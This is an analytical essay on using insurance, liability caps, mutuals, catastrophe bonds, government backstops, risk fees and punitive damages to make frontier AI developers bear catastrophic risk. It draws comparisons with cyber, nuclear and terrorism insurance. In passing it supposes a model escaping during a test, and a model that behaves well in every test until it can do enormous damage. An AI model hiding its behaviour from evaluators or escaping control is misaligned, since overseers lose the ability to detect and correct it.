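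The evidence from storage tanks is less relevant to AI than it looks. In one study, the economist Haitao Yin and colleagues found that costly leaks from underground fuel tanks became more than 20 percent less frequent after a state closed its public cleanup fund and owners turned to private insurance. This study compared private insurance with a state fund, whereas Trout's test compares insurance with no insurance. Insurers could also learn from thousands of similar tanks, but there are only a few frontier AI developers to learn from.

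### The record of cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, offer discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why this mostly didn't happen.

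Insurers lacked data because the law generally required companies to report breaches of personal information but not other attacks. Hackers also kept changing their methods, so the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

Insurers also had trouble judging how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company could answer yes and still leave old accounts unprotected. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that only the firewall had this protection. Refusing to pay may teach other customers to answer accurately, but it could not prevent an attack that had already happened.

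Because insurers couldn't measure security well, most set prices by revenue and industry. Suppose a retailer pays $60,000 a year for insurance and spends $200,000 on security that halves its chance of an attack. If its premium is still $60,000 the next year, the insurer gains from the spending and the retailer gets no discount.

Competition made it harder for insurers to inspect their clients closely. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many insurers kept using questionnaires even though more accurate methods existed, because they did not want to upset clients. Brokers and clients wanted quick assessments, and an insurer that asked for more information could lose business to a competitor.

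Insurers could also save money without making anyone safer. A survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite found that in 2015 companies that suffered a data breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. An insurer could therefore save a lot by making its customers harder to sue. Trout, who is more optimistic about insurers, acknowledges that some of them supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. This kept evidence of negligence out of court but made it harder for the company to fix the problem.

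Schneier's *On Cybersecurity Insurance* quotes a study that found insurers rarely wrote basic security procedures into their contracts and offered discounts that gave companies only a slight reason to improve. Boing Boing's *Why haven't cyberinsurers exerted more pressure on companies* (2019) quotes the same study's warning about standardised assessments, both questionnaires and external scans of a company's systems. A company that wants a good score has a reason to improve whatever the assessment measures, even if something else matters more.

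This is good evidence that insurers were weak regulators, but it doesn't show whether insured companies suffered more attacks than similar uninsured ones. According to *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, earlier research was mixed on whether cyber insurance changes how hard companies try to prevent attacks.

Cyber insurers have also improved. Trout says they now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making such measures standard. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site, says insurers also charge companies with good safeguards less, but it gives no figures. Multi-factor authentication would probably have spread somewhat anyway, because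 stolen passwords were a growing problem and large software companies were promoting it.

CSIS says that cyber insurers' requirements determined what companies did in practice, and that the market matured over about 20 years without a way for insurers to verify what customers told them. Both claims can be true, because companies may have installed whatever insurers asked about on the application form without anyone checking how well it worked.

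Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim's insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work. But in a 2025 IBM study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, 13 percent of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those had no access controls for their AI systems. This suggests that insurers could make a useful start by requiring access controls and checking that they work, even before experts agree on how to control a frontier model.

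### What nuclear insurers did

Nuclear power is Trout's main example of insurance working well. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant owners set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL is a mutual, meaning its policyholders own it, so they share the savings when accidents become rarer.

A nuclear plant's owner must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's inspection body, to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). INPO's findings also affect NEIL's premiums. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes the rating agency AM Best as saying that NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities. Federal rules require plants to have property insurance, so an owner that left INPO would struggle to keep its plant open.

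INPO has ways besides insurance premiums to press nuclear plant owners on safety. It once gave the federal regulator damaging information about a plant owner, whose chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs.

Insurance did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Plant operators already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which belongs to insurance companies rather than to plant owners. ANI's nuclear engineers inspect plants, and it adjusts premiums according to what they find. Trout admits that the sceptics have a point, though nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without ANI. He also takes the accident as a sign that mutuals, which their policyholders own, work better than insurers owned by investors.

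Trout writes that serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The accident itself may also explain the fall, since the owners had just seen it damage their whole industry. The regulator also tightened its rules at about the same time as the owners created INPO and NEIL, so we can't tell from the fall in incidents how much each change contributed.

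NEIL also has a simpler incentive to prevent accidents than an AI insurer would. It insures the plants themselves, so a meltdown could cost its members billions of dollars even if no outsider were hurt. If a model helped criminals attack hospitals, the developer's data centres would be undamaged. The developer's insurer would mainly cover legal claims, so it could save money by defeating the hospitals in court as well as by preventing the attack.

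Under negligence law, an insurer that covered every frontier developer might prefer low safety standards, because helping one developer adopt a better test could make the others easier to sue for not using it. Trout therefore thinks insurance would work better with strict liability, which gives insurers less to argue about in court.

### Whether a crude price is enough

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to set premiums by a developer's size and sector. Trout replies that even these rough prices would give a developer a reason to slow down, because it would pay more if it released its models more widely or in more dangerous industries.

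Suppose a developer expects to earn $30 million a year by offering an agent to hospitals, but its insurer would charge an extra $40 million a year for the risk. The developer would stay out of hospitals. This is the right result if the agent would do an average of $40 million of harm a year. But if the developer can't prove to the insurer that a safer agent would do only $5 million of harm a year, it would face the same charge for that agent and have no reason to build it.

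Insurance may also have little effect on the release date. In an earlier example, an insurer charged $1.62 billion a year for $20 billion of cover. If the developer owed this only while its model was on sale, waiting three months would save it about $405 million. In another example, a three-month delay cost $4 billion, about ten times as much.

Insurers now have much less influence than that. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for newer AI risks. At the prices Trout reports for catastrophic cover, a policy of that size would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, so a 20 percent discount for better safety would save at most $6 million. If a developer puts its own money in a captive instead, no outside insurer has a reason to inspect it.

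### Audits of AI systems

Insurers have more influence over smaller companies that sell AI products, because customers may demand proof of insurance. Some insurers already examine the product itself. CSIS reports that Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and that Beazley asks its customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Hindustan Times says insurers often base AI policies on simulations that measure how likely errors are, which amounts to an audit.

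A test gives an insurer better information than a questionnaire. Testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour is also much easier than testing a nuclear reactor, as Trout points out. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat such tests during the policy, hire experts to attack the system, and, before settling a large claim, require a technical report on what went wrong. They cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had mature governance for autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence that insurers are too trusting.

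AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. To meet it, a company selling the bill-paying agent would have to protect customers' data, for example, and submit to the auditors' tests. Because the standard is for AI agents, it could make this one safer without affecting how a frontier developer tests or secures the underlying model.

Certified agents could fail less often than uncertified ones even if AIUC-1 had no effect. Suppose certified agents fail on 1 percent of tasks and uncertified agents fail on 3 percent. Certification may have improved the agents, or careful companies may have been more likely to apply. The study of monitored drivers found both effects. A fairer comparison would test the same agents before and after certification, on tasks the auditors hadn't used.

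AIUC also has mixed incentives. It sells insurance, so a standard that is too demanding would drive customers away, but a lax one would lead to more claims. Its founders have ties to AI safety groups. Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Rajiv Dattani is on the board of METR, which has staff inside Anthropic, and that Rune Kvist is on the board of the Center for AI Safety. These ties suggest that both founders care about safety, but they also mean that METR is not fully independent of the AI insurance business.

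David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has argued that insurance could strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls, Hindustan Times reports. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny executives cover under directors and officers insurance. Executives at the largest developers could then have to pay for a lawsuit themselves, which might worry them more than a higher premium for the company.

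In 2026, two OpenAI employees reportedly emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring. An executive who might lose insurance by ignoring such an email would have a personal reason to act on it, but also a reason to discourage staff from sending one. An insurer could reduce that danger by denying cover only to executives who knew of a serious problem and did nothing, and by asking more questions of a developer whose staff never report serious problems.

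## Proposals for losses too large for private insurers

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for newer AI risks, and a disaster could cost hundreds of times as much. Unless a law settles in advance who pays for the uninsured losses, victims get what the developer can afford and whatever a government chooses to add. The United States has passed such laws for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and most proposals for AI borrow from one of them.

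### Reactor accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets the order in which people pay for a reactor accident. These are the figures for July 2025, from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (the NRC is the federal nuclear regulator):

1. Private insurers pay up to $500 million, under a policy that the owner must buy for each site.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next $15 billion, up to about $158 million per reactor.
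3. If a court expects claims to exceed that, the owners pay up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Congress decides whether to provide anything further.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the private cover and the owners' basic share come to $15.5 billion. The surcharge raises the total to about $16.3 billion, and the owners owe nothing beyond that. If losses are higher, Congress must "thoroughly review" the accident and act to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public", according to the U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, but there is no fund for this. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima accident at ¥7.9 trillion, then about $70 billion. If an accident in the United States led to claims that large, victims would depend on Congress for roughly three-quarters of their compensation.

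Victims of a smaller accident can get money quickly. After Three Mile Island, insurers gave evacuated families cash for living expenses without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. The last lawsuit over the accident didn't end until 2003.

The act gives each reactor owner little financial reason to be careful. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. Insurers pay $500 million, and the owners share the other $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor. The owner that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner. It also loses its reactor, and the regulator can take its licence, but these deterrents are separate from the claims. Sharing the claims does give the other owners a reason to monitor its safety.

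In the act's early decades, the federal government provided the cover above the private policies for a fee. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the government set this fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Running a plant more safely therefore did not reduce the owner's fee.

### Terrorist attacks

When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans. Trout and colleagues describe grounded airlines and stalled building projects. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that Congress responded in 2002 with a backstop, a promise to repay insurers for part of any very large loss. In return, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, which can refuse it.

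Suppose an insurer collects $5 billion a year in premiums for the types of policy the program covers, then faces $11 billion in claims from an attack.

- The insurer pays the first $1 billion, because its deductible is 20 percent of those premiums.
- It pays a fifth of the other $10 billion, and the government pays the remaining $8 billion.
- If no other insurer had large losses, the Treasury must then collect 140 percent of what it spent, or $11.2 billion, through surcharges on business policies across the country.

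The government pays nothing unless the year's insured losses reach $200 million, and it doesn't cover total losses beyond $100 billion. Taxpayers may bear part of the cost of the largest attacks, because the Treasury doesn't have to recover its money once insurers' own payments exceed a yearly threshold ($58.7 billion in 2026).

Insurers pay the government nothing before an attack. Afterwards, every business that buys the affected types of insurance pays the surcharge, however careful it was and whether or not it bought terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues call this a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. The damage is probably modest, because the owner of an office block has limited control over the risk of terrorism. An AI developer has far more control over whether its model causes a disaster, so the same subsidy would do more harm in AI.

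The program seems to have kept terrorism insurance on sale. The U.S. Treasury finds this insurance generally available and affordable, and insurers earned about $64 billion in premiums for it from 2003 to 2025. But Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, notes that no event has ever triggered the program, so it has never paid a claim. The program expires at the end of 2027. In September 2026 the Senate voted to extend it to 2034, but the House had passed a different version in June, so the two chambers still had to agree on one.

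Few AI disasters would qualify. The Treasury secretary has to certify that somebody carried out the attack to coerce the public or influence the government, which rules out a model escaping during a test or criminals using one to steal money. The same gap affects ordinary hacking, and the think tank FDD (2026) has urged the Treasury to recommend a separate federal reinsurance program for cyber losses. Such a program might help victims of an AI-assisted attack whatever the attacker's motive. But unless it charged developers, it would give them no reason to prevent such attacks.

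One part of the terrorism program would be useful for AI without any subsidy. Each year the Treasury invents an attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario was set in Ashburn, Virginia, a hub for data centres, and included cyber losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI catastrophes. It would be cheap, and insurers might learn in advance how many of their policies a single failure could affect.

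### Who would pay for an AI disaster

Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one of them causes $300 billion of harm. The table shows where the money would come from under present law and under the main proposals. (The $200 billion cap comes from *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* and the $2 billion policy from Trout. The other figures are invented.)

| Design | Who pays first | Who pays next | Harm left unpaid |
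| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present law, no insurance | The developer, $100 billion | Nobody | $200 billion |
| Liability capped at $200 billion and fully insured | Insurers, $200 billion | Nobody | $100 billion |
| Compulsory $2 billion policy from a mutual | The mutual, $2 billion | The developer, $100 billion | $198 billion |
| $1 billion catastrophe bond | Investors, $1 billion | The developer, $100 billion | $199 billion |
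| Shared residual liability | The developer, $100 billion | The other four, $50 billion each | None |
| Federal backstop on the nuclear model | The mutual, $2 billion, then all five developers, $10 billion each | The government, $248 billion | None |
| Government indemnity in return for fees | The government, $300 billion | Nobody | None |

Every design that covers the full loss relies on money from the developer's rivals or from taxpayers. Such a design can also make the developer less careful, an effect the table does not show.

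### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout adapts the nuclear rules to frontier developers. A developer would be strictly liable for a catastrophe, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance for it. The rules would also apply to events that could easily have become catastrophes. Lawmakers could define these events by the size of the loss, the kind of failure, or the target, such as a power grid.

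The liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. Suppose a $2 billion claim could fall on the developer, a cloud company or a maker of hospital software. Each company's insurer would need capital in case its own customer lost, so together they might set aside $6 billion for a single $2 billion loss. With only one possible defendant, $2 billion would be enough. But the software maker would have less reason to be careful. Trout thinks this matters less as models become more autonomous, because the businesses using them control less of what they do. A developer could still reclaim money from a customer through a contract.

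The cap is the most disputed part because it works like a subsidy for taking risks. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so victims get more money if the cap is well above the developer's assets and the developer is insured up to the cap. In the table, they receive $200 billion instead of $100 billion.

That answer was good for a start-up in 2024 but doesn't fit Anthropic in 2026. Its shareholders could lose about $1.5 trillion if a disaster destroyed the company. In the earlier example of a $2 trillion accident, a developer that took all of this into account spent $1.70 billion on care. A $200 billion cap would lower that to $0.69 billion and raise the chance of the accident from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 400. Trout expects a cap much above $200 billion to make developers do less but not take more care. The example instead assumes that extra care keeps helping,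 and nobody has data to show which assumption is right. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by setting the cap higher for more valuable companies.

A more immediate problem is that nobody sells $200 billion of cover for one company. The compulsory policy would therefore have to be far smaller than the cap, and a developer without enough money of its own could not pay the difference.

A liability shield, such as the one in the RISE Act, is worse for victims than a cap of this kind because they would lose some claims without gaining an insurer who could pay the others.

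### A mutual that developers could not avoid

By 2025 Trout was proposing a smaller sum, with a few developers at the very frontier carrying at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Insurers would need a strong financial rating and could not exclude the usual worst cases, such as failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons.

He contrasts this with a mandate that sounds tougher because it applies to many more companies, but that requires only about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them and compete on price for the rest. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, so his own version bars captives.

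Since hardly any insurer would sell a developer $2 billion of cover, the requirement could stop AI development. Trout wants governments to prevent this by encouraging developers to form a mutual, as nuclear plant owners did. If the developers refused, regulators would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. A mutual would return its surplus to its members, and they could lend it engineers who understand the models.

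If five developers shared the cost of a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million. The one at fault would also owe everything above the policy limit, so it would still have most of its reason to be careful. The other four would together pay $1.6 billion for another developer's accident, so they would have a reason to inspect that developer beforehand. But $400 million is about what Anthropic will pay SpaceX for four days of computing at full capacity. At the rates insurers quoted to Trout, 6 to 10 percent of the coverage, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year, at most about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Developers could easily afford the policy, so its price alone would hardly slow them down.

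The power to refuse cover would matter more than the price. A developer that skipped a required test could lose its insurance, and without insurance it could not legally operate. The members could use that power to enforce a safety standard that no single company would adopt alone. Because they would also be competitors, they could use it to keep a newcomer out or to agree on a slower pace, which might break antitrust law. Insurers providing the cover jointly would have less interest in protecting the leading developers.

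A high insurance requirement could shut out small firms even if the mutual treated them fairly. To avoid this, Trout proposes applying it only to the few companies at the frontier, or requiring less cover from companies that do less business. He also argues that allowing captives would hurt small firms, because the largest companies would insure themselves and the rest would be unable to find cover. But exempting small companies leaves out the ones that liability deters least, because they could pay so little of the damages.

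Trout also considers the worry that an insurer with a guaranteed market might lobby to weaken the liability it covers. He cites a study of the major American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found little evidence of such influence. A second worry is that governments might come to depend on private inspectors and never develop their own expertise. He accepts this danger but notes that insurers have sometimes helped regulators by testing a safety measure and then lobbying to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags.

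### Making rivals pay

Benjamin Friedman proposed in 2025 that a developer at fault for a loss should pay until it has nothing left, and that other developers should share the rest of the bill. Trout and colleagues, who summarise the proposal, call it residual liability.

This proposal improves on the nuclear rules in one respect, because the company at fault pays first and pays everything it has. Its rivals would also have far more reason to watch it than members of a $2 billion mutual would. A rival that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of owing $50 billion would expect to lose $500 million a year, compared with $4 million a year for a mutual member that saw the same chance of owing $400 million.

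The rivals would need some way to act on what they found. Nuclear plant owners could rely on a regulator able to close a plant, but OpenAI can't order Anthropic to stop a training run. Developers would also have to reveal their secrets to competitors or trust an inspector to keep them. If nobody could restrain a careless company, residual liability would mostly punish careful ones. Each careful company would owe $50 billion just as frightened customers were abandoning AI, and some might go bankrupt too. A foreign developer outside the reach of American courts might pay nothing.

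### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond transfers a loss to investors. Suppose a developers' mutual sells $1 billion of three-year bonds. The investors' money goes into a trust, and each year they receive the interest safe bonds would pay plus, say, 8 percent of their investment. If no disaster occurs before the bonds mature, they get their $1 billion back. If one does, the trust pays it to the mutual for claims. The investors can't default because the trust already holds their money, but the mutual pays $80 million a year for the protection.

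Hurricane bonds attract investors partly because storms have little to do with share prices. An AI disaster would be more closely tied to them. Trout and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's launch, the top AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Investors who held both shares and a bond covering AI disasters could lose on both at once, so they would want a higher return on the bond.

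The price of catastrophe bonds would show how likely investors think a disaster is, as some people hope, only if investors knew what the developer knows and someone had first done the same expensive assessment that an insurer does. These bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. They could add a little money to a mutual, but a developer would become more careful only if its own conduct changed the price it paid.

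### A federal backstop

Trout and colleagues called in July 2026 for private insurers, perhaps with a mutual and catastrophe bonds, to pay first and for the government to cover the excess. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also uses Price-Anderson as its model, but for a wider range of products, including medical software and self-driving cars. Private insurers can already price many of those risks, so the case for public money is weaker there than for a frontier developer's worst accident.

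A backstop could add to charity hazard. Trout and colleagues reply that the government would help victims and essential companies anyway. If it agreed to the backstop beforehand, it could at least demand something in return, such as premiums, better security and more openness. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private company could produce, from classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons.

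The reply is convincing about victims but less so about developers. In the table's backstop, the developer at fault pays $10 billion directly and $0.4 billion through the mutual, and keeps nearly $90 billion of the $100 billion it would lose under present law. Copying the nuclear layers could therefore remove about nine-tenths of what a rich developer has to lose. Congress could preserve the developer's incentive to avoid a disaster, and avoid rescuing the company, by spending public money only after the developer had used up its own. The mutual would then pay $2 billion, the developer $100 billion and the government $198 billion, and victims would still be paid in full.

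### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout would require any developer training a model above a certain size to buy an indemnity from the government, which is a promise to cover the developer's liability. If a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be the expected cost, $100 million. Because developers would pay before anything goes wrong, they couldn't avoid the fee by going bankrupt later. Economists would call it a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to others.

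The problem is how to estimate the 1 in 10,000. Trout suggests a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, scored by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn money when their answer is more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 40 percent of experts put the danger above some level, but respondents had predicted that only 25 percent would, those 40 percent earn a reward. Someone who privately believes the danger is high will tend to expect that belief to be more common than other people expect, so answering honestly seems the best way to earn the reward.

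Developers would still want a low fee, so Trout would ignore a company's own estimates when setting its fee, make sure that most respondents were independent, and fine collusion. These precautions may produce honest answers, but the experts could still all be wrong. The method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, and nobody can check their estimates against events because the disaster has never happened.

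The fee also needs to reflect a developer's safety, not just the size of its models. Trout recommends basing it on the computing power used for training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers that used the same amount might then pay the same fee even if one took far more care. That would discourage large models but repeat the flaw he found in the old nuclear fees. To avoid this, the survey would have to judge each developer's precautions separately, which is much harder.

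Trout's proposal includes spending the fees on safety research that would reduce the danger for everyone. He would use quadratic financing, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. The subsidy therefore goes to research that several companies want but none would pay for alone. A developer could abuse the formula by splitting its contribution among friendly companies, so the government would have to check who was really paying.

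### Punitive damages for a disaster that has not happened

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would instead use punitive damages, which courts can already award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. When a developer's risky decision leads to a smaller accident, these damages would make the developer pay for the much larger disaster that the same decision might have caused. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* also recommends expanding punitive damages to deal with catastrophic, uninsurable risks.

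Suppose a developer releases a model with inadequate security. The decision carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million. No company could pay for the disaster itself. But the decision also carries a 5 percent chance of a smaller break-in that reaches court. The extra damages needed in that case are

(1/10,000 × $1 trillion) ÷ 0.05 = $2 billion.

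Before the release, the developer expects to pay 5 percent of $2 billion, or $100 million, on top of ordinary compensation for the break-in. That $100 million equals the expected harm from the disaster. If better security would remove the danger for $60 million, it is now worth buying, and this incentive does not require a court to collect $1 trillion.

The calculation depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure.

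| Chance of the disaster | Expected harm | Extra damages needed in the smaller case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $20 million |

Reasonable experts could defend any of these rows, and different juries would choose different ones. Trout expects such estimates to vary wildly and doubts that they would make developers more careful. A developer facing that uncertainty might decide it is safer to spend money on lawyers than on security.

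Punitive damages might also lead a developer to prevent the small break-in rather than the disaster. Suppose a cheap filter cuts the chance of the break-in from 5 percent to 1 percent but doesn't affect the chance of the disaster. The developer's expected punitive damages fall from $100 million to $20 million, although the overall danger is almost the same. A court could correct for this by awarding $10 billion instead of $2 billion, but only if it knew that the filter had reduced only the chance of the break-in.

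The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the break-in did $10 million of harm, the $2 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, and before the release the developer would expect to pay only $4.5 million in punitive damages. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit, which would include nearly all the victims of an imagined disaster.

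One precedent supports Weil's proposal. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But the main potential victim in that case was the company that won the award. Congress would face less legal risk if it charged a fee in advance, because a fee doesn't punish anyone.

Punitive damages are also hard to combine with compulsory insurance. Many states don't let insurers pay them, and Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning them would make AI liability easier to insure. Weil, who contributed to their report, wants to expand them. Both positions make sense, because insurers need predictable losses and Weil's proposal relies on penalties large enough to account for a possible disaster.

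Punitive damages, however large, don't help when a disaster comes without a smaller accident first. A model might behave well in every test and every ordinary use until it had the opportunity to do enormous damage. If 60 percent of the expected harm came from disasters of this kind, even perfectly calculated punitive damages would make developers pay for only the other 40 percent.

### When there is nobody left to compensate

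Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate and no government to pay compensation. Capped liability, mutuals, bonds and backstops would still discourage survivable accidents that might lead to extinction, but they would not charge developers for the risk of extinction itself. Fees and punitive damages could, because developers would pay them before any extinction occurred.

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, the lives of the 340 million people in the United States are worth about $4.4 quadrillion, so a fee equal to the expected loss from a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them all would be about $440 billion. No developer had that much cash in late 2026, so the fee would amount to a ban. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the fee would be about $440 million, which the largest developers could pay without much trouble.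 Whether anyone could build a model would therefore depend almost entirely on a risk estimate that nobody could check.

Insurance prices can't control these risks, so regulation has to. Trout himself writes that insurance and liability should not fully replace regulation. A regulator could impose the tests, waiting periods and blocks on unsafe models that Amodei proposed in November, or forbid a training run. It would know no more than an insurer about the true odds, and it could be too strict or too lenient. But it would only have to decide whether the danger was too high, not how much money would make it acceptable.
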